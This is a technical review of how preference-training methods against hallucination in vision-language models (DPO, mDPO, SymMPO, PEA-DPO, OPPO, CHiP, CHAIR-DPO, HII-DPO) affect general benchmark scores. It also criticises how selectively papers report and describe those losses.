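For the DPO model in the 7B column, Qiu and colleagues scored weights released with the BPO paper rather than training their own. In another experiment, they ran plain DPO on LLaVA-1.5-7B themselves after removing the easiest 10 percent of the BPO pairs, which leaves nearly the same training set. That model scored 53.4 on GQA and 50.3 on SEED-Bench. Its loss on GQA was about half as large as that of the released weights, and its loss on SEED-Bench was almost twice as large. Removing 25 or 50 percent of the pairs gave similar results. LLaVA-1.5-7B therefore clearly lost general ability when trained on this dataset, but the 17-point fall on GQA comes from one set of weights and is a poor estimate of what plain DPO usually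 does.

OneVision lost less than LLaVA-1.5 on SEED-Bench and MME perception. This may be because it is a stronger base model, but the training also differed. Qiu and colleagues updated all of OneVision's weights at a learning rate of 5e-7, while they trained LLaVA-1.5 with LoRA at 2e-6.

The drops in general scores did not come with a large reduction in hallucination. On Object HalBench, the share of responses with invented objects fell from 54.7 to 43.3 percent for the 7B model, from 56.3 to 39.0 for the 13B and from 41.3 to 34.3 for OneVision. But POPE scores fell by about a point for all three, and on AMBER the share of the 13B model's descriptions with a hallucination rose from 33.9 to 45.7 percent. DPO need not cause large losses on GQA and SEED-Bench. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost less than 3 points on each test after plain DPO with 10,000 pairs from either VLFeedback, which GPT-4V rated, or LLaVA-RLHF,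 which people rated, though its MME perception score still fell by 142 and 95 points, respectively. With the BPO data, DA-DPO recovered most of the same model's loss on both tests.

LLaVA-Bench scores rose for both LLaVA-1.5 models and fell for OneVision. AMBER coverage also rose for the LLaVA-1.5 models, from 51.0 to 58.4 percent for the 7B and from 52.4 to 61.9 percent for the 13B, and fell from 74.8 to 66.5 percent for OneVision. The LLaVA-Bench judge rates answers partly on level of detail, so the scores may largely reflect how much each model's answers now include, but three models are too few to establish this.

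OneVision's fall on LLaVA-Bench also depends on how the model is trained. *MM-RLHF* (2025) describes training the same 7B model on a broader preference dataset, which covers conversation and safety as well as visual understanding. The model's conversation scores rose by more than 10 percent on average, without any tuning of the training settings.

### Matched runs of DPO, mDPO and SymMPO

In *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) compared loss functions on the same data with the same settings. They trained both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 separately with plain DPO, mDPO and their own method, SymMPO. Each run made two passes over 21,400 image-prompt pairs at a beta of 0.1.

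To build the preference pairs, they sampled several answers from the base model and had a 32-billion-parameter vision-language model write a detailed caption of the image. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then sorted the claims in the answers into those that agreed with the caption and those that contradicted it. It wrote the chosen answer from the claims that agreed and the rejected answer from the others. The content therefore came mostly from the base model, but the final wording was DeepSeek-V3's.

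SymMPO responds to a theoretical objection to mDPO. DPO's prompt term cancels only when both answers share the same image and question. The image term in mDPO compares one answer under two different images, so its two prompt terms differ and need not cancel. SymMPO pairs each image $m$ with a similar image $m'$ and gives each its own correct answer, $y$ and $y'$. The model then learns to prefer the right answer for each image:

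$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(y\mid m)-\Delta(y'\mid m)]\big)-\log\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(y'\mid m')-\Delta(y\mid m')]\big)$$

If $m$ shows a refrigerator with a blueberry yogurt and $m'$ a similar one with a carton of juice, the yogurt caption should be preferred for $m$ and the juice caption for $m'$. Each comparison uses a single image, so the unwanted term cancels as in ordinary DPO. SymMPO adds these comparisons to the DPO loss, along with an anchor like mDPO's and a small penalty that keeps the two margins similar in size.

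| Measure | Base model | DPO | mDPO | SymMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar, 7B | 33.3 | 33.4 | 34.2 | 34.8 |
| MMStar, 13B | 33.1 | 33.0 | 35.0 | 35.2 |
| Responses with invented objects (%), 7B | 56.5 | 12.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| Responses with invented objects (%), 13B | 51.2 | 15.4 | 20.9 | 20.4 |

Plain DPO reduced the number of responses with invented objects by 77 percent for the 7B model and 70 percent for the 13B, while MMStar scores changed by only one or two answers out of 1,500. Those reductions are much larger than the ones Qiu and colleagues found with their DPO models. The mDPO models gained roughly 14 and 28 answers on MMStar; the original mDPO paper included no general benchmark. These gains are more credible because Liu and colleagues had no reason to favor a rival method.

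MMStar has little room to show a large loss in these models, though, because guessing among four options would score about 25 and LLaVA-1.5 scores only about 8 points above that. On SEED-Bench, Qiu and colleagues' LLaVA-1.5 models lost a fifth to a third of their margin above guessing. The same proportional loss on MMStar would be 2 or 3 points. The DPO models' scores did not fall nearly that much, which suggests that training on this data reduces general ability less. But one run per model, on a test where scores are this close to chance, is thin evidence.

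Results on HallusionBench, a harder test in the same table, are less reassuring. Its 1,129 questions cover visual illusions and errors that arise when a model relies on its expectations more than on the picture. Plain DPO lowered accuracy from 41.7 to 40.2 percent for the 7B model and from 43.5 to 39.5 percent for the 13B model. mDPO also lowered the 13B model's accuracy, to 39.9 percent, although it raised that model's MMStar score by almost 2 points. SymMPO raised accuracy at both sizes.

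### Released weights in other teams' tests

Liu and colleagues also ran MMStar on weights other teams had released. Yu and colleagues had earlier done the same for HA-DPO and POVID in the RLAIF-V paper. POVID makes rejected answers by editing good ones or distorting the image. HALVA contrasts correct phrases with invented ones, TPO rewrites answers topic by topic, and OPA-DPO first fine-tunes the model on corrected answers so that those answers are already fairly probable when DPO begins. All the models in the table started from LLaVA-1.5-7B.

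| Method | Responses with invented objects (%), Liu and colleagues | MMStar, Liu and colleagues | MMStar, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 56.5 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| HALVA | 49.1 | 32.3 | – |
| HA-DPO | 44.9 | 32.6 | 32.9 |
| POVID | 35.9 | 34.4 | 34.3 |
| RLAIF-V | 9.9 | 34.6 | 35.4 |
| OPA-DPO | 6.1 | 33.1 | – |
| TPO | 5.0 | 34.2 | – |

In the table, methods that reduce hallucination more do not consistently score lower on MMStar. HALVA and HA-DPO changed hallucination least and have the lowest MMStar scores, while RLAIF-V and TPO greatly reduced hallucination and slightly improved MMStar scores.

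The two teams' results agree closely on HA-DPO and POVID. HA-DPO's small loss is also consistent with the MME losses its own paper reports for LLaVA-1.5. RLAIF-V's gain shrinks from 2.1 points in its own team's test to 1.3 in the rival team's. Yu and colleagues also tested methods that change how the model picks its next word without changing its weights. Of these, VCD scored 33.8 and OPERA scored 32.9, so the score can move half a point in either direction without any training.

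RLHF-V appears to gain the most in Liu and colleagues' table, from 25.4 for its base model, Muffin-13B, to 31.0. Muffin's score is about chance level. RLHF-V's full training also includes fine-tuning on VQAv2, which may have taught the model to answer such questions, so we can't attribute the gain to the preference stage. Yu and colleagues had scored RLHF-V at 33.2, more than 2 points higher than Liu and colleagues did.

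Scores copied between papers can mislead even more. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, tested HA-DPO's released weights and found no loss of AMBER coverage (52.1 percent against 51.6 for the base model). Qiu and colleagues list HA-DPO's coverage as 33.6 percent against 51.0 for the base model, in a group of reference rows that they mark as not directly comparable. Read alone, those figures would mean that HA-DPO's descriptions lost a third of the objects they used to mention.

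Their tests of RLAIF-V found a side effect that MMStar would not detect. On POPE's hardest set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 84.9 to 81.6 percent, while precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right, rose from 89.1 to 95.0 percent. The model evidently answers "yes" less often and misses more objects that are present. Yang and colleagues describe the same tendency in their own OPA-DPO models. MME also uses yes-or-no questions, so RLAIF-V might lower a model's MME score without lowering its score on a multiple-choice test.

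Newer base models may have more useful content to lose. In *SARGO*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B with mDPO, OPA-DPO and SymMPO, using each method's original settings. The share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination fell from 60.8 percent to between 36.5 and 44.1 percent. Coverage, the share of annotated objects that the descriptions mention, also fell, from 74.2 percent to 68.8 with mDPO, 66.9 with SymMPO and 66.6 with OPA-DPO. LLaVA-1.5-7B's coverage is only about 50 percent before this training, and mDPO did not lower it.

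### The same preference data on weak and strong base models

In *Instruction-Oriented Preference Alignment for Enhancing Multi-Modal Comprehension Capability of MLLMs*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2025) varied the data instead of the loss. They trained Qwen2-VL-7B, a much stronger model than LLaVA-1.5, separately on each of six preference datasets, using ordinary DPO, LoRA and one pass over the data. They repeated most of the comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

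The RLHF-V, RLAIF-V and TPO datasets target hallucination. For VLFeedback, GPT-4V rated answers from 12 models on helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. MMPR mainly targets step-by-step reasoning. The sixth set, IPA (instruction-oriented preference alignment), is the team's own. A model checks whether each answer is consistent with a reference answer, leaves out nothing important and follows the instruction. Answers that pass are used as the chosen ones in preference pairs, and those that fail as the rejected ones. Its 89,000 pairs cover charts, documents, science questions and arithmetic as well as photographs.

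The tests include MM-Vet and OCRBench. MM-Vet has 218 open questions that combine skills such as recognition, reading text and arithmetic, and a GPT-4 model grades the answers. OCRBench tests how well models read text in images. The first row gives the base model's scores, and the other rows give changes from those scores in points.

| Training data | MMMU | MMStar | MM-Vet | MME perception | LLaVA-Bench | OCRBench | MM-Vet on LLaVA-1.5-7B |
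|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base score) | 53.8 | 60.7 | 63.1 | 1,676.3 | 76.6 | 86.2 | 29.2 |
| RLHF-V | −0.9 | +0.3 | −2.7 | +5.7 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| RLAIF-V | 0.0 | +0.4 | −4.9 | −2.2 | +2.2 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| TPO | −0.2 | +0.2 | −3.1 | +5.7 | +2.3 | −0.1 | +2.1 |
| VLFeedback | −0.1 | 0.0 | −2.5 | +6.1 | +4.8 | +0.4 | +3.6 |
| MMPR | +0.5 | −2.2 | −1.4 | +4.2 | +6.9 | +0.1 | – |
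| IPA | +0.8 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +11.1 | +7.4 | +1.1 | +4.9 (filtered) |

Training on the three hallucination datasets left general scores almost unchanged, except on MM-Vet. It did little to reduce hallucination either. POPE rose by 0.2 or 0.3 points, and the average MMHal-Bench rating fell by 0.1 or 0.2. General scores may have held steady simply because this training hardly changed Qwen2-VL. RLHF-V and RLAIF-V had sharply reduced hallucination in the models they were built for.

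MM-Vet scores fell with all five competing datasets, but all five changes are measured from the same base score. If that score was high by luck, all five would look like losses. The original Qwen2-VL report gives 62.0 for MM-Vet, 1.1 points lower than Wang and colleagues measured. Using 62.0 as the base would shrink the fall from 4.9 to 3.8 points with RLAIF-V data and from 1.4 to 0.3 with MMPR. The hallucination datasets would still show losses, though 1 point on MM-Vet is about two questions.

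The last column is the best comparison here for isolating the effect of the base model, because the data and protocol are the same. The RLHF-V, TPO and VLFeedback sets lowered MM-Vet for Qwen2-VL and raised it for LLaVA-1.5. MMStar and MMMU also rose slightly for LLaVA-1.5 with all four borrowed datasets. A plausible reason is that older models wrote many of the answers in these sets, so learning from them could help a weak model and hold back a strong one. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

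IPA raised every general score for Qwen2-VL, which shows that preference training can improve general ability when the data are designed for that. But IPA had an advantage in this comparison, because Qwen2-VL itself generated, revised and checked many of the answers in IPA's data, making the data closer to on-policy than any of the rival sets. Results on Qwen2.5-VL-7B partly answer this objection, because that model did not write the data and IPA still raised its scores on MMMU by 2.2 points, MMStar by 1.8, MM-Vet by 2.7 and LLaVA-Bench by 12.1.

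Wang and colleagues report that training the weaker model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on the same full IPA set made it worse. They suspect that its low-resolution vision encoder cannot resolve the details that the longer answers describe. The 4.9-point gain came only after they removed all answers longer than 150 words. Even an accurate answer can be a bad training target if it describes details the model cannot detect.

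### The range of effects

For each of seven benchmarks, the table gives the largest fall and the best result from the comparisons above, including those of plain DPO with the VLFeedback and LLaVA-RLHF datasets. It leaves out RLHF-V's gain over Muffin, Qiu and colleagues' runs with DA-DPO or filtered data, and MMPR and IPA, which have broader aims.

| Benchmark | Largest fall | Best result |
|---|---|---|
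| GQA | −16.7 (LLaVA-1.5-7B, BPO data) | −1.3 (LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-RLHF data) |
| SEED-Bench | −14.0 (LLaVA-1.5-13B, BPO data) | −1.6 (LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-RLHF data) |
| MME perception | −142.2 (LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLFeedback data) | +6.1 (Qwen2-VL-7B, VLFeedback data) |
| MME cognition | −41.8 (LLaVA-OneVision-7B, BPO data) | +36.4 (LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-RLHF data) |
| MMStar | −1.0 (LLaVA-1.5-7B, HALVA) | +2.1 (LLaVA-1.5-7B, RLAIF-V; 13B, SymMPO) |
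| MM-Vet | −4.9 (Qwen2-VL-7B, RLAIF-V data) | +3.6 (LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLFeedback data) |
| LLaVA-Bench | −7.1 (LLaVA-OneVision-7B, BPO data) | +8.3 (LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLFeedback data) |

Only Qiu and colleagues ran GQA and SEED-Bench, and they did not run MMStar. The tests or the BPO data could therefore explain why scores fell on GQA and SEED-Bench but not on MMStar, and running MMStar on their models would help to tell which. LLaVA-1.5-7B appears on both sides of the table, so the base model alone does not determine the result. The dataset alone does not determine it either, since VLFeedback gave both the largest fall and the best result on MME perception.

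These comparisons don't include MMBench, so the evidence on it comes from papers that present a new method. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) reports seven scores from five benchmarks, including MMBench, MME and MM-Vet, and six of the seven were stable or slightly higher after training. In *Reasoning Matters* (2026), which studies models that reason at length before answering, the new method scores higher on MMBench than the untrained model and all the rival methods. *Stop learning it all to mitigate visual hallucination* (2025) applies one method to five base models, including LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and InternVL-2.5. It reports that scores on MMBench, MM-Vet and a science test mostly held steady or improved, with slight declines on some general measures. Because all these results are for finished methods that researchers chose to publish, they are better evidence that a drop in general scores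 can be avoided than of how common such drops are.

### Differences that a shared base model does not remove

When a comparison uses released weights, the models share a base model but differ in almost everything else, including the preference pairs, loss, learning rate and number of updates. Any of these could explain why HA-DPO scores lower than RLAIF-V on MMStar. The comparison shows users how the downloaded models perform, which is useful, but it doesn't identify the cause of the difference.

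Wang and colleagues used the same loss and settings for every dataset, but one pass over a larger dataset involves much more training. MMPR has about three million pairs, IPA has 89,000, and the original RLHF-V set had about 1,400. If RLHF-V data has little effect, that may be because the model received few updates, not because the content is harmless to general benchmark scores.

Even in the matched runs of Liu and colleagues, training changed the models by different amounts. mDPO and SymMPO add terms to the DPO loss, and with the same learning rate and beta, these terms change the size and direction of the updates. After training, 12.9 percent of the plain DPO model's responses contained invented objects, compared with 19.9 percent for mDPO, so their MMStar scores come from models that hallucinate at different rates. A more direct comparison would tune each method until the models hallucinated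 equally rarely, then compare their general scores. None of these studies did that, and none repeated its main runs with several random seeds to see how much the general scores vary by chance.

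## How consistently papers report general benchmarks

Papers on preference training against hallucination rarely use the same general benchmarks, and they often describe a lower score as comparable to the base model's. In a sample of eleven papers from 2023 to 2026, two report no general benchmark and three report only one. Eight report scores from before and after training, and in seven of them at least one score fell.

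The sample consists of papers on eleven methods. Eight are HA-DPO, RLHF-V, RLAIF-V, mDPO, CHiP, CHAIR-DPO, HII-DPO and P2-DPO. The other three are HDPO, from *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2024); OPPO, from *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026); and PEA-DPO, from *PEA-DPO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

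These eleven papers are a convenience sample, picked by method name, and are too few to estimate rates for the whole field. The sample lacks the original papers on several well-known methods, including CLIP-DPO, POVID, CSR, V-DPO, HSA-DPO and OPA-DPO. It also leaves out the DA-DPO and SymMPO papers, which are useful for comparing methods because they report general scores, so counting them would make such reporting look more common than it is.

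### What the eleven papers report

The table covers standard tests of abilities other than avoiding hallucination. Each change is the number of points gained or lost from the base model's score to the score with the paper's finished method.

| Method | Base models trained | General benchmarks | Base score given | Change | Developers' description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HA-DPO | MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 | MME | yes | up for two models, down for LLaVA-1.5 | "a clear improvement" |
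| RLHF-V | Muffin | LLaVA-Bench (90 questions), VQAv2 | LLaVA-Bench only | average down | "comparable" |
| RLAIF-V | LLaVA-1.5, OmniLMM | MMStar | yes | up for both | no performance sacrificed |
| mDPO | Bunny, LLaVA-1.5 | none | – | – | – |
| HDPO | LLaVA-1.5 (7B, 13B) | MM-Vet | no | no figure | "a slight improvement" |
| CHiP | LLaVA-1.6, Muffin | MMBench, MMMU, ScienceQA, LLaVA-Bench | LLaVA-1.6 only | −0.8 to +1.3 | slightly better or "comparable" |
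| CHAIR-DPO | LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-MORE | MME, SEED-Bench, MMMU, ScienceQA, AI2D | yes | mixed for LLaVA-1.5, mostly down for LLaVA-MORE | "comparable"; "a reasonable penalty" |
| P2-DPO | LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL (3B, 7B) | none in the main text | – | – | – |
| HII-DPO | LLaVA-1.5 (7B, 13B) | VQAv2, TextVQA, ScienceQA, MM-Vet | yes | −0.7 to +2.8 | "a marginal performance trade-off" |
| OPPO | LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-NeXT | MMBench, MMMU, LLaVA-Bench | one unnamed model | −0.6 to +1.4 | maintained or slightly better |
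| PEA-DPO | LLaVA-1.5 (7B, 13B) | MMStar, AI2D, LLaVA-Bench, MMMU | 7B only | −1.9 to +4.2 | better or "comparable" |

No benchmark appears in more than four of the eleven papers. The counts for the three most familiar ones are:

- **MMBench:** two papers, on CHiP and OPPO. Both methods lowered the score on the English version, by 0.8 and 0.6 points.
- **MME:** two papers, on HA-DPO and CHAIR-DPO, with five base models between them. The perception score rose for three models and fell for two.
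- **LLaVA-Bench:** four papers. The score rose with CHiP, OPPO and PEA-DPO, and the average of its three skills fell with RLHF-V.

None of the papers reports a GQA score for a preference-trained model, and only the CHAIR-DPO paper reports SEED-Bench scores. Qiu and colleagues found their largest losses on these two tests, so most of the papers could not have shown a similar loss.

Newer papers tend to report more general benchmarks. None of the five papers from 2023 and 2024 reports more than two, while five of the six newer ones report at least three.

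The papers' descriptions of their general benchmark scores vary less than the scores do. Of the seven papers whose scores fall, RLHF-V, CHiP, CHAIR-DPO and PEA-DPO describe at least one lower score as "comparable", and OPPO says its method maintains or slightly improves general performance. HII-DPO acknowledges a small trade-off, as does CHAIR-DPO for one of its two models. HA-DPO does not mention its fall.

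None of these developers says how far a score could fall and still count as "comparable", though the word can fairly describe a change of half a point.

### PEA-DPO and the fall on MMMU

Feng and colleagues designed PEA-DPO for models that assign an answer nearly the same probability whether or not the relevant part of the image is visible. They make 30 copies of each training image, each with a random 9 percent hidden, and compare each copy with the original using CLIP, a model that represents images as vectors. They use the least similar copy as the rejected image, assuming that its mask covers something important. In the refrigerator photo, that mask might hide the yogurt.

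The version they tested differs from ordinary DPO in having neither a reference model nor a beta. If $h(y\mid m)$ is the average log-probability per token of answer $y$ given image $m$, the loss for one example is

$$\max\big(0,\ 1.5 - [h(y_w\mid m_w) - h(y_l\mid m_w)]\big) + 0.2\,\max\big(0,\ 4.5 - [h(y_w\mid m_w) - h(y_w\mid m_l)]\big)$$

where $m_w$ is the original image and $m_l$ the masked one. The first part compares the chosen and rejected answers, and the second compares the chosen answer under the two images. Each part stops contributing once its difference reaches the target. The second target is demanding. A difference of 4.5 means that the average token of the chosen answer is about 90 times as probable with the original image as with the masked copy. Most words in a caption do not depend on what the mask hides, so many examples probably never reach it.

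The method cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's Object HalBench responses with hallucinated objects from 53.6 to 4.3 percent. Feng and colleagues then tested general ability, explaining that preference training may harm it.

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B | With PEA-DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 30.3 | 32.8 | +2.5 |
| AI2D (questions about diagrams) | 49.1 | 51.9 | +2.8 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 82.3 | 86.5 | +4.2 |
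| MMMU, validation | 32.1 | 30.8 | −1.3 |
| MMMU, test | 35.3 | 33.4 | −1.9 |

The PEA-DPO paper reports that the trained model "outperforms" LLaVA on the first three benchmarks and keeps "comparable performance" on MMMU. It concludes from these results that PEA-DPO preserves and even slightly improves general capabilities.

A rise of 2.5 points on MMStar counts as better, while a fall of 1.9 on the MMMU test set counts as no change, though the two are similar in size. The sizes of the tests make this harder to defend. The rise is about 38 more correct answers out of 1,500 on MMStar, and the fall is about 200 fewer out of 10,500 on the MMMU test set. If each score came from an independent sample of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.7 points for MMStar and 0.7 for the MMMU test set. By that rough measure, the fall is better established than the rise. The score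 on the validation set also fell, by about 12 answers out of 900, though that fall would be unremarkable alone.

A fairer summary is that the model improved on three tests and became somewhat worse on college-level questions. (The starting scores also differ from those in other papers: 30.3 on MMStar is 3 points below the figure that two other teams give for the same model.)

Feng and colleagues trained 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models but report general scores only for the 7B one. They compare that model with a dozen other methods on hallucination but not on general ability, so it's unclear whether plain DPO on the same data would have done better or worse on MMMU.

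The PEA-DPO paper's evidence on lost detail has a similar problem. AMBER coverage fell from 51.0 to 46.7 percent for the 7B model, which the paper attributes to more cautious answers. For the 13B model it fell from 51.0 to 50.0 percent, but the table gives the untrained 7B and 13B models identical scores on all four AMBER measures. One row is probably a copy of the other, in which case the 13B comparison has no reliable baseline. The paper also reports that PEA-DPO's recall of objects on Object HalBench, 52.3 percent, was close to the 54.5 percent of a rival method, DAMA. Without the base model's recall, this comparison cannot show how much training reduced recall.

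### OPPO and a test chosen to find the tax

Zou and colleagues call the alignment tax a persistent problem and look for it in reading text in images, a skill they expected preference training to damage. OPPO builds on their observation that models often attend to the right part of an image and still answer wrongly. In one example, a model misread the bus number 727 as 720 while attending to the number.

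The method uses three versions of each image: a stronger one $m_+$, which enlarges the regions the model attends to for the question; the original $m$; and a weaker one $m_-$, blurred with noise. With $\Delta$ as the log ratio defined earlier, its main added term is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta_1[\Delta(y_w\mid m_+)-\Delta(y_w\mid m)]\big)-\log\sigma\big(\beta_2[\Delta(y_w\mid m)-\Delta(y_w\mid m_-)]\big)$$

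The loss falls when the chosen answer gains more probability from clearer evidence. OPPO adds this loss to the DPO loss, along with terms that give extra weight to words that differ between the two answers and limit drift token by token.

Zou and colleagues compared OPPO with plain DPO, mDPO and CHiP, running all evaluations in the same pipeline, with the same judge where a test needed one. They trained on 8,000 examples from RLAIF-V and TextVQA. Changes from the untrained model are in brackets.

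| Training | MMBench | MMMU | LLaVA-Bench | Average of the three | KIE-HVQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1 | 31.8 | 74.7 | 58.2 | 43.5 |
| DPO | 67.2 (−0.9) | 30.9 (−0.9) | 75.5 (+0.8) | 57.9 (−0.3) | 29.0 (−14.5) |
| mDPO | 67.8 (−0.3) | 31.5 (−0.3) | 75.9 (+1.2) | 58.4 (+0.2) | 27.8 (−15.7) |
| CHiP | 68.3 (+0.2) | 31.0 (−0.8) | 75.8 (+1.1) | 58.4 (+0.2) | 28.4 (−15.1) |
| OPPO | 67.5 (−0.6) | 32.3 (+0.5) | 76.1 (+1.4) | 58.6 (+0.4) | 31.6 (−11.9) |

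On the first three tests, the training seems to lower general scores very little. The average rises for three of the four methods, but only because of LLaVA-Bench, which has 60 questions and is graded by a language model. On the average of MMBench and MMMU alone, all four methods score slightly below the untrained model: DPO by 0.9 points, mDPO and CHiP by 0.3, and OPPO by 0.05. OPPO also falls more than mDPO on MMBench. The claim that OPPO maintains general performance is reasonable for these three tests, but they don't clearly show that it does so better than the other methods.

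Results were very different on KIE-HVQA, which tests reading text in document images. All four methods lowered accuracy by 27 to 36 percent relative to the untrained model, even though part of the training data came from TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images. The same training raised accuracy on TextHalu-Bench, a test of hallucinated text, by 0.3 to 1.4 points. A paper that reported only the hallucination test and the three usual general tests would have shown a clear success.

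Zou and colleagues believe the fall is partly due to KIE-HVQA's long and detailed prompts, and that training a 7-billion-parameter model against hallucination may impose "a mild instruction-following tax". That explanation is plausible, but they do not test it with shorter prompts, and "mild" understates a loss of more than a quarter of the original accuracy. Their account is still more useful than most, because they published a large loss for their own method and named a possible cause.

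Their main text calls the untrained model only "Baseline". They trained three models, so a reader can't tell from the main text which one these scores belong to, or whether the general tests and KIE-HVQA used the same one.

### CHiP's general scores in two papers

CHiP applies preference training to whole answers, to the segments where two answers differ, and to single tokens. It also trains the model to prefer the original image over a noisy one. The paper covers LLaVA-1.6-7B (also called LLaVA-NeXT) and Muffin-13B, both trained on 5,000 pairs from RLHF-V, but reports general benchmark scores only for LLaVA-1.6.

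| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.6-7B | With CHiP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU, validation | 35.8 | 36.8 | +1.0 |
| MMMU, test | 31.7 | 32.1 | +0.4 |
| MMBench, English | 67.4 | 66.6 | −0.8 |
| MMBench, Chinese | 60.60 | 60.82 | +0.22 |
| ScienceQA | 70.10 | 70.15 | +0.05 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 74.9 | 76.2 | +1.3 |

CHiP reports that it outperforms the base model on five of six datasets, and it describes its MMBench score, which is 0.8 points lower, as comparable. The first claim is true, but the five include ScienceQA, where the gain is 0.05 points, or about two answers out of 4,241. If that gain counts as a better score, the MMBench drop should count as a worse one.

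The base model's scores may not come from the same test setup as the trained model's. The table marks only the MMMU test score as reproduced, noting that LLaVA-1.6 had no official result for it. The developers also used a newer judge for LLaVA-Bench. The remaining base scores therefore appear to come from the official LLaVA-1.6 results. If so, the changes on those tests combine the effect of training with any difference between the two setups, so they don't measure the alignment tax as defined here.

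CHiP's developers found that it raised scores on MMMU and lowered them on English MMBench. In OPPO's tests of CHiP, Zou and colleagues found that MMMU fell by 0.8 points and English MMBench rose by 0.2. Both teams found a gain of just over 1 point on LLaVA-Bench. The training data differed, and the base models may have too, so the disagreement doesn't show that either team made a mistake. But one table isn't enough to conclude that CHiP raises MMMU scores or lowers MMBench scores.

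### CHAIR-DPO and the choice of base model

CHAIR-DPO has one of the broadest sets of general tests in the sample, and its developers report the results for both models they trained. The method samples two answers from the model, uses an object detector to find invented objects in each, and labels the answer with the smaller share of invented objects as preferred. It drops pairs with equal shares, which removes almost 90 percent of the data and leaves 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 77,000 for LLaVA-MORE-8B. LLaVA-MORE is trained in the same two stages as LLaVA-1.5 but uses a newer language model, LLaMA-3.1.

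The scores below are for the setting with the strongest reduction in hallucination.

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-MORE-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MME perception | 1,474.3 → 1,518.8 (+44.5) | 1,531.5 → 1,412.6 (−118.9) |
| MME cognition | 314.6 → 375.0 (+60.4) | 353.3 → 335.4 (−17.9) |
| SEED-Bench | 61.6 → 60.7 (−0.9) | 64.1 → 64.1 (0.0) |
| MMMU | 34.2 → 35.2 (+1.0) | 39.4 → 36.8 (−2.6) |
| ScienceQA | 69.0 → 69.3 (+0.3) | 76.3 → 74.2 (−2.1) |
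| AI2D | 56.4 → 54.7 (−1.7) | 61.8 → 59.0 (−2.8) |

Four of the six scores rose for LLaVA-1.5, while five of the six fell for LLaVA-MORE. A paper limited to LLaVA-1.5 could therefore have claimed a small general gain and missed the decline in LLaVA-MORE. Nine of the eleven papers in the sample trained LLaVA-1.5, and it was often the only model with published general scores.

The CHAIR-DPO paper openly reports the penalty for LLaVA-MORE and argues that it is acceptable given the large fall in hallucination. Many users might agree, since the share of that model's descriptions containing a hallucination dropped from 38.4 to 14.2 percent on AMBER. However, the paper's conclusion refers to "minimal regression on standard benchmarks", which does not fit the 119-point fall on MME perception in its table.

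### HII-DPO's tests of other methods

HII-DPO trains on photographs with an object masked out, such as the sink in a bathroom, choosing those where the model still claims to see the object. The chosen and rejected answers begin identically and differ in one sentence. The HII-DPO paper compares the method with seven others on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using their public weights or training on public preference data. The first row gives scores, and the other rows give changes. A dash marks a missing score.

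| Method | VQAv2 | TextVQA | ScienceQA | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base score) | 78.5 | 58.2 | 66.8 | 31.0 |
| Re-Align | −6.6 | −10.2 | −0.2 | −2.2 |
| mDPO | – | −10.9 | +0.5 | – |
| HA-DPO | −0.9 | −1.5 | +2.9 | −0.4 |
| POVID | −1.3 | −1.6 | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| RLAIF-V | −3.3 | −3.1 | +1.4 | −1.1 |
| TPO | −2.6 | −2.9 | +0.3 | −5.3 |
| SENTINEL | −0.1 | 0.0 | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| HII-DPO | −0.7 | 0.0 | +1.8 | +2.8 |

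Whether these methods appear to harm general ability depends heavily on the benchmark. Every method with a VQAv2 score lost points on it and none gained on TextVQA, but seven of the eight gained on ScienceQA. The RLAIF-V paper relied on MMStar, where the method's score rose, and did not report the 3-point losses shown here. The mDPO paper included no general benchmark. In this table, mDPO lost almost 11 points on TextVQA, although Liu and colleagues found that it raised MMStar scores.

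HII-DPO's developers had an interest in their own method looking good, so their results call for some caution, but they report losses for it too. On the 13B model, HII-DPO lost 0.5 points on VQAv2 and 0.4 on TextVQA while gaining 1.2 on ScienceQA and 0.2 on MM-Vet. HSA-DPO, a rival method, fell on all four tests at that size, by between 0.3 and 2.0 points. Some of the losses on VQAv2 and TextVQA may be answer-format failures, because both tests expect very short answers.

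HII-DPO also added its masked images to SENTINEL's training. This cut the share of Object HalBench responses with invented objects from 5.5 to 1.5 percent, but all four general scores fell by 0.4 to 1.4 points. HII-DPO calls the drop an "inevitable performance degradation". This is one of the few places in the sample where a paper attributes lower general scores directly to stronger suppression of hallucination.

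### The effect on an average of published results

An average of published changes would be misleading if developers were more likely to publish favourable scores. Suppose that training had no effect on four benchmarks and that each score varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. The average change would be zero, but if each developer published only the best of the four, the average published change would be about +1 point, and preference training would seem to improve general ability.

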